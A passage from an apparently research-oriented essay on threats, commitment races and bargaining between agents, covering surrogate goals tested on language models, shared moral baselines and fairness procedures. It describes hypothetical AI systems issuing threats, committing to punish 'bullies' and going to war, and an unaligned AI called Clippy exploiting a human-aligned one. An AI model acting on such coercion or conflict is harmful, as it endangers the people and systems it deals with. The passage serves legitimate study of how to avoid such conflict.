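In COSTLY, the subject could have an agent that minds the photographer burning 5 as much as it minds publication. If he threatens to burn 5 instead, and carries out the threat when the agent refuses, she loses nothing. But the photographer has to believe that her agent has this goal, and even then he may not care which threat he makes. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, which would give the photographer a reason to prefer the harmless one.

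They tried four ways of giving language models such a goal and tested them on 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure both worked much better than a simple prompt. In the three-step procedure, a model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat and responds to that. The methods using this procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

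A surrogate goal doesn't help in SALE, because the magazine wants the picture and won't pay the photographer to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues limit their method to threats to do something the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. With a surrogate goal, Bob doesn't have to decide whether Alice's demand is reasonable, but he still has to distinguish her from someone who was going to run the advertisements anyway.

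### A moral baseline for agents with different values

What people owe each other doesn't normally depend on who committed first. If the photographer and the subject both accepted that she has a right to privacy, he wouldn't publish, and neither would need to commit before the other. A shared moral baseline could therefore prevent a race to commit first, which the policy-relative baseline can't do.

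It is hard to get agents with different values to share a baseline. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war.

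The subject can still use a moral baseline on her own. If the photographer predicts that she will never pay for her privacy, he leaves her alone in COSTLY and SOUGHT, even if he thinks privacy is nonsense. Her principle leaves her worse off only in SALE, where she loses 100 instead of 30. She might accept that loss because she hates rewarding people who wrong her, but then her payoffs should have included that hatred from the start.

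Agents might also adopt a right to privacy as a convention, without agreeing that it is morally correct. In SALE, the photographer gains 20 from publication and the subject loses 100. An agent that is equally likely to be in either role would lose 40 on average from publication, so it has a selfish reason to support the convention. But an agent that knows it will always be the photographer would give up 20 under the convention and get nothing back.

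DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, partly because more kinds of agents will accept them. DiGiovanni also notes that evolution tends to produce a preference for symmetrical ideas of fairness. AIs with very different values might lack that preference, or might not think the risk of conflict outweighs the gains from exploiting others.

Yudkowsky has proposed a way for agents to avoid conflict when they disagree about fairness. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. If the other rejects this, the agent offers a series of outcomes that are worse for both and increasingly unfair to itself, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two series should meet unless the agents' ideas of fairness are very far apart. Both lose a little compared with agreeing immediately, so neither gains by exaggerating what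 it thinks is fair.

DiGiovanni doubts that every agent would agree to take part. In the example, an AI called Friendly shares human values and one called Clippy doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down in an ordinary confrontation, and it wouldn't mind a fight very much. If Clippy accepts the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst conflict can no longer happen, so it may demand more. Clippy therefore stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.
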